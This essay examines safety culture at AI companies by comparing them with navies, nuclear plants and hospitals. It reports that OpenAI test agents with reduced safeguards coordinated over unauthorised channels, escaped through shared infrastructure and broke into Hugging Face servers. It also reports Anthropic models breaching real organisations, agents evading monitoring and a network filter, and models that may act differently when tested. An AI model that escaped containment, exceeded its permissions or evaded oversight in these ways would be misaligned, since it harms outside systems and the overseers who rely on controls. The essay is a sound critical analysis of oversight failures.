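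One of Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organisation was a reluctance to let people learn its main tasks by trial and error. By that standard, OpenAI's method was close to the opposite of what the carriers and nuclear plants did. Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, other people and systems catch the mistake before it causes a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

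OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures are useful, but they do not address the complaint about who works at OpenAI and how they think.

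Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, did address that complaint in a response that Mowshowitz reproduces. He called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and agreed that safety engineering from other fields was not well enough established in AI. He thought that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. A current employee has less reason than a departing one to concede this, so his agreement strengthens the case. But Achiam conceded a lack of professional practices and did not call the whole culture broken.

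Robinson is a good witness in some ways. He had contact with the teams that built and tested the models through his reports, and Achiam described him as sober and free of fixed opinions about human extinction. But Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that anyone who spends three years at a company may absorb its assumptions. He also left because he disagreed with how the company worked, and staff who were satisfied had no such reason to publish an essay.

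Some current and former OpenAI staff disagree about whether iterative deployment was a mistake. Miles Brundage, who used to work there on policy and later led the proposal for graded audits, regretted helping to spread the idea. He accepted that some lessons come only from experience, but thought the term had become an excuse for companies to release products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the practice had been a great success. He argued that if it was now too dangerous to build much larger models, the company would have learned that through iterative deployment. His argument works only if people can recover from the mistake that the company learns from.

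### Experienced people in fast-growing companies

Robinson wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He gave no percentage, but if 10 per cent of staff had served longer than he had, and the company grew and lost staff at steady rates, about 52 per cent would have served more than a year. This figure is the share with more than 3.5 years' service raised to the power 1/3.5, or 0.1^(1/3.5).

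| Assumed share with more than 3.5 years' service | Implied share past one year | Implied share past two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 27% |
| 5% | 42% | 18% |
| 1% | 27% | 7% |

The situation in the first row resembles that of an aircraft carrier, where half the officers leave each year. Carriers coped with this turnover partly because they had long-serving chief petty officers. OpenAI could hire people with long service in other hazardous industries, but Robinson had not met any.

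Anthropic has grown even faster since its founding. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and that it now has more than 5,000 staff. Its headcount has therefore at least tripled each year on average. If it had tripled every year and nobody had left, a third of the staff would have been there for more than a year and a ninth for more than two. The true shares are probably higher, because a company of seven can triple far more easily than one of 2,000. A proper estimate would need recent yearly headcounts and the rate at which people leave.

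Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people working on AI safety, and many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to treat AI as a major danger. They therefore shared a background before they arrived, as the rangers did from forestry school. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. These sources are few and anonymous, and people often remember a small company fondly. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

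Counting safety staff is harder still. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to give figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so by this count at most about 3.4 per cent worked on safety. Glass.ai counted generously, including people with generic job titles and fellows on temporary contracts, but it probably missed some staff because it relied on public data.

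OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and again offered no alternative. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 materially understated its safety staff, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Sharing the work this way could be a strength, as it is on an aircraft carrier's deck, where everyone has a duty to halt operations. But the Navy's submarine programme has a separate safety office as well as careful workers. Outsiders can count that office's staff, while a claim that everyone works on safety is much harder to check.

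Several people who might have passed on the norm have left. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its team on controlling far more capable AI, resigned in May of that year. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left after writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had also left by the time Robinson resigned, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

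Staff who leave an AI company may take their standards with them, as Navy chiefs do when they change ships. Anthropic, for example, began with people from OpenAI who thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. But the Navy keeps the experience of a chief who moves, whereas an AI company loses the experience of anyone who joins a rival, and confidentiality limits what that person can pass on.

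### What newcomers can learn

AI companies have published little about how they teach safety to new staff. Their safety frameworks are public, and large technology companies generally give some security training. But an outsider cannot tell from either whether recruits learn to recognise a dangerous result, as trainee air traffic controllers learn to see which two aircraft will come too close.

Robinson's description of OpenAI's work as "perpetual sprints" is one reason to doubt that AI developers have this practice. The new naval officers who learned from compact discs did badly when busy colleagues had no time to teach them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies research on disasters to AI, lists permanent rush among the conditions that lead to accidents, because people who fall behind schedule tend to catch up by cutting safety work. It also cites an old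 finding from software engineering that adding programmers to a project can slow it down, since more people have to coordinate. A company in a hurry has an incentive to let recruits start work before they understand the job.

Newcomers also learn from what happens to people who raise doubts. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson, the head of safety reporting, thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. A recruit who sees him give up may conclude that there is little point in trying. This is speculation, and a study of recruits' first months at an AI company would be better evidence than resignation essays.

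### The Hugging Face attack as an organisational failure

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives firmer evidence, because OpenAI and outside investigators examined it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests of the hacking ability of several of the company's models, which were running with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

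According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that teams saw misaligned activity by agents in late May but raised no alarm. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

The full technical report, which OpenAI (2026) published on 26 August, also found that safeguards it already used in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The company therefore had a suitable check but had not relied on it to protect its own research. Three organisational weaknesses stand out, and its plan responds to each:

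| Check | What went wrong | What OpenAI planned |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the tests | Agents got out through shared infrastructure | Network and access protections across research, tighter confinement and regular security testing |
| Monitoring | The tests ran with reduced safeguards, though product safeguards would have flagged the attack | More monitoring and alerts, including checks on the models' written reasoning |
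| Raising the alarm | Teams saw misbehaviour in May and did not escalate it | A stronger, centralised process for responding to incidents |

Centralising the response may help if staff did not know whom to tell, but it will help less if they had come to regard misbehaving agents as normal. The strange behaviour did no obvious harm for about seven weeks, and the shuttle's damaged O-rings had also seemed harmless at first. An engineer who often sees agents looking for loopholes may stop thinking another example is worth reporting. The public accounts do not establish which explanation is right. A policy requiring staff to report odd behaviour would have to define what counts as odd, but staff would learn that largely from each other.

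OpenAI produced its plan about six weeks after the attack, a little faster than the Navy created SUBSAFE after losing *Thresher*. But IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's report left open which standards and governance structures the industry should adopt. In September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. This failure shows that the company was still running risky training before all of its protections worked, though it does not prove that the company had learned nothing, since new protections take time to build.

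Anthropic's failure seems to have been more ordinary. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that two Claude models and an unreleased internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic traced the breaches to misconfigured tests, going back to April, that had let the models reach real systems. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 machines. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

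Redundancy is meant to catch errors like a misconfigured test, because a second person or an automatic check can notice the mistake before the test runs. The Navy asks several people to sign for work on a certified part for the same reason. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. The disclosure may mean that the fault was widespread, or that the company had started looking harder.

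Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts by models to get past restrictions or evade monitoring. As in Edmondson's hospital study, a high count may reflect honest reporting rather than poor safety. The companies at least collected the incidents and disclosed some of them. To show that they had learned from the incidents, they would need evidence that the same kinds of failure became rarer under equally thorough monitoring.

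### Shared norms among the staff

Many AI researchers share a concern about their industry. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, one colleague wrote in a group chat that this was "what we’ve all been saying". A New York Times report republished by The Irish Times describes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google discussing his resignation in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, said publicly that there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

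Some staff at AI companies organised. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", one of several letters that staff of the leading companies signed. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aimed to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. These ties across employers resemble those among British train drivers.

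The researchers also have some of the drivers' bargaining power. Companies compete so hard for the best of them that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi reports that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI replied that it valued internal debate but ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology.

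This evidence has two weaknesses. First, bargaining power based on scarcity belongs mainly to a small elite. A new engineer who notices a suspicious log cannot use a famous name as leverage and has no strong union to call. Second, on 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, whom Mowshowitz identifies as safety researchers, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep systems safe. The dismissals may have been justified, but staff who do not know the details could easily learn to keep quiet.

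The other weakness is that most of the agreement concerns how fast the industry should move. A person can sign a petition to slow AI development without knowing whether to stop a colleague's test. Surgeons and their residents agreed that a resident must report a complication, which is a narrower rule and more useful in daily work. The silence at OpenAI in May suggests that its teams lacked an equally firm duty to report strange behaviour by agents.

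Staff and former allies also disagree about the main danger and who can handle it. Robinson worries most about loss of control in the longer term, but his proposals are mostly about preventing ordinary mistakes. Mowshowitz welcomes the proposals but thinks they would be inadequate for AI much more capable than people. He credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture, but says he has met employees there who believe they will muddle through because they are better organised than their rivals. These were private conversations, so nobody else can check how common that attitude is.

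The division over Anthropic became public when the company listed on the stock market in November. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". This is a loss of trust among a community that once supplied most of Anthropic's staff. Employees who dismiss these critics as hostile may also stop listening to them, and the company would then lose a source of correction.

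Disagreement about the likelihood of extinction need not matter much for a safety norm, just as the departments' rival theories did not matter much at Diablo Canyon. Staff who disagree about superintelligence could still agree that anyone who sees an agent contact an outside system must report it, and that nobody may restart the run until someone has investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about the dangers they foresee than about such duties.

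The evidence about Meta is older and concerns social media. Kroll and colleagues recall that a former chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", and that a former employee, Frances Haugen, testified that the company had ignored findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Neither example shows how Meta's AI teams behave now. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed an AI model because of safety and security concerns.

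### Who looks from outside

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. This was more access than outsiders usually get to an AI company after an accident.

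But the investigation concerned the agents, as its title indicates, and covered 26 June to 13 July. Staff had missed the warning signs earlier, in late May. This largely left OpenAI itself to answer the main organisational question of why nobody raised the alarm. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board interviewed members of Boeing's door team, studied their training and read their text messages, and Boeing had no say in whether to let it in.

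METR wants future investigations to be more thorough. According to The Decoder, it says that independent investigators would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. Investigators currently need the company's consent. Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to match this, but neither promise gives the evaluators power to stop anything.

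That power matters as much as access. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may only make an organisation look open to scrutiny. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was a formality. In their view, being allowed to raise a concern is very different from being able to prevent the outcome, which depends on whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. The sailor on the flight deck has such an agreement, but an engineer at an AI company may have to argue the case each time.

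### Borrowing from other industries

Robinson and Achiam want AI companies to adopt the methods of older hazardous industries, and Kroll and colleagues make the fullest case for doing so. They argue that AI is not so new that its developers must invent safety from scratch. Many kinds of complex system have surprised their designers, and accidents often happen even when every part works as intended. A model that passes its tests can therefore still be part of an unsafe system, because safety also depends on the network, the monitoring, the schedule and the people who receive the warnings.

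The events at Hugging Face fit this description well. The danger came from a combination of capable models, reduced safeguards, shared infrastructure and teams that did not pass on what they had seen. A better model might have behaved better, but each of the other weaknesses was also within the company's control.

Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons mostly from disasters, so their evidence has the opposite weakness to the Berkeley project's. Rushing and staying silent may be just as common in companies that never have a serious accident. They also attribute the loss of the submarine *Scorpion* to a shortened overhaul, although the cause of the sinking remains uncertain.

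The first of four difficulties in transferring safety practices from other industries to AI developers is a lack of routine experience with the hazards. Safety cultures in aviation and medicine grew around checklists and drills for hazards that staff meet every week, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. Many of the gravest risks from AI are rare or still in the future, and would mostly fall on people outside the company. Staff can't rehearse for a catastrophe that nobody can describe in detail, and may learn to treat safety drills as paperwork.

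AI companies also do not understand their main hazard. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson called alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend, a science problem and said "we don’t know how." If an AI company copied SUBSAFE without understanding its hazard as well as the Navy's engineers understood theirs, its signed certificates could be little evidence of safety.

Rapid change makes experience less useful. Achiam thought practices could become inadequate within a year, whereas a newcomer to nuclear weapons design needed about five years to become useful. Lessons a veteran learned from one generation of models may mislead her about the next. She may also have learned when to distrust a reassuring result, and that skill will probably last longer.

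Competition is the hardest problem for a company to solve from the inside. The staff and other sources in The Irish Times describe executives who accept that AI is dangerous but also have to consider stock market flotations, Chinese rivals and the chance that an agreement to pause would break competition law. American nuclear companies could exchange safety lessons because most had regional monopolies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

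Hatz lists many other differences between AI and nuclear technology, including AI's wide range of uses and the lack of agreement about its risks. She still thinks the comparison is useful because it can supply concepts and show which policies are unlikely to work. Her review concerns weapons and treaties more than the daily work of a power plant, so its support for learning from the nuclear industry in general is stronger than its support for any particular practice.

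These objections are stronger against some practices than others. A company can't yet certify that a highly capable model will behave well, because nobody knows what evidence would be sufficient. But whatever the model turns out to be like, the company can have a second person check the configuration of a test, require staff to report unexpected contact with outside systems, and give someone who isn't responsible for the release date the authority to stop a run. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were largely of the kind these practices address. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Borrowed practices would therefore give the companies more time, but they would still need the new science that Robinson also called for.

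A company also cannot simply acquire the culture along with the practices. Kroll and colleagues take up Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power, and that it makes some actions seem legitimate but does not itself carry them out. A nuclear safety engineer who joined OpenAI could teach her colleagues how her old plant handled near misses. But if her new managers overruled her whenever a launch was close, her colleagues would learn from that instead.

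### Workers without an apprenticeship

The older industries passed their norms from person to person. At AI companies, agents that never served an apprenticeship now do part of the work. This may weaken the transfer of norms, an inference that the events of July give some support. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and shared ways of exploiting weaknesses. An agent that read the board could pick up the others' methods much as an apprentice picks up a shortcut, but far faster.

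Companies shape agents mainly through training and written instructions. According to Mint, one person wrote most of Anthropic's 84-page "constitution" for Claude. Like any code, it leaves the reader to decide whether it applies to a case. Robinson similarly said in his radio interview that people will not be able to tell a system more capable than themselves exactly what to do, so they will need it to want to do the right thing.

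Companies might have some advantages over the supervisors of human apprentices, because they can test an agent thousands of times, read much of its written reasoning and correct every copy at once. But Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports Robinson's concern that a model may recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. The surgeons Bosk observed had much the same problem with residents who hid their mistakes.
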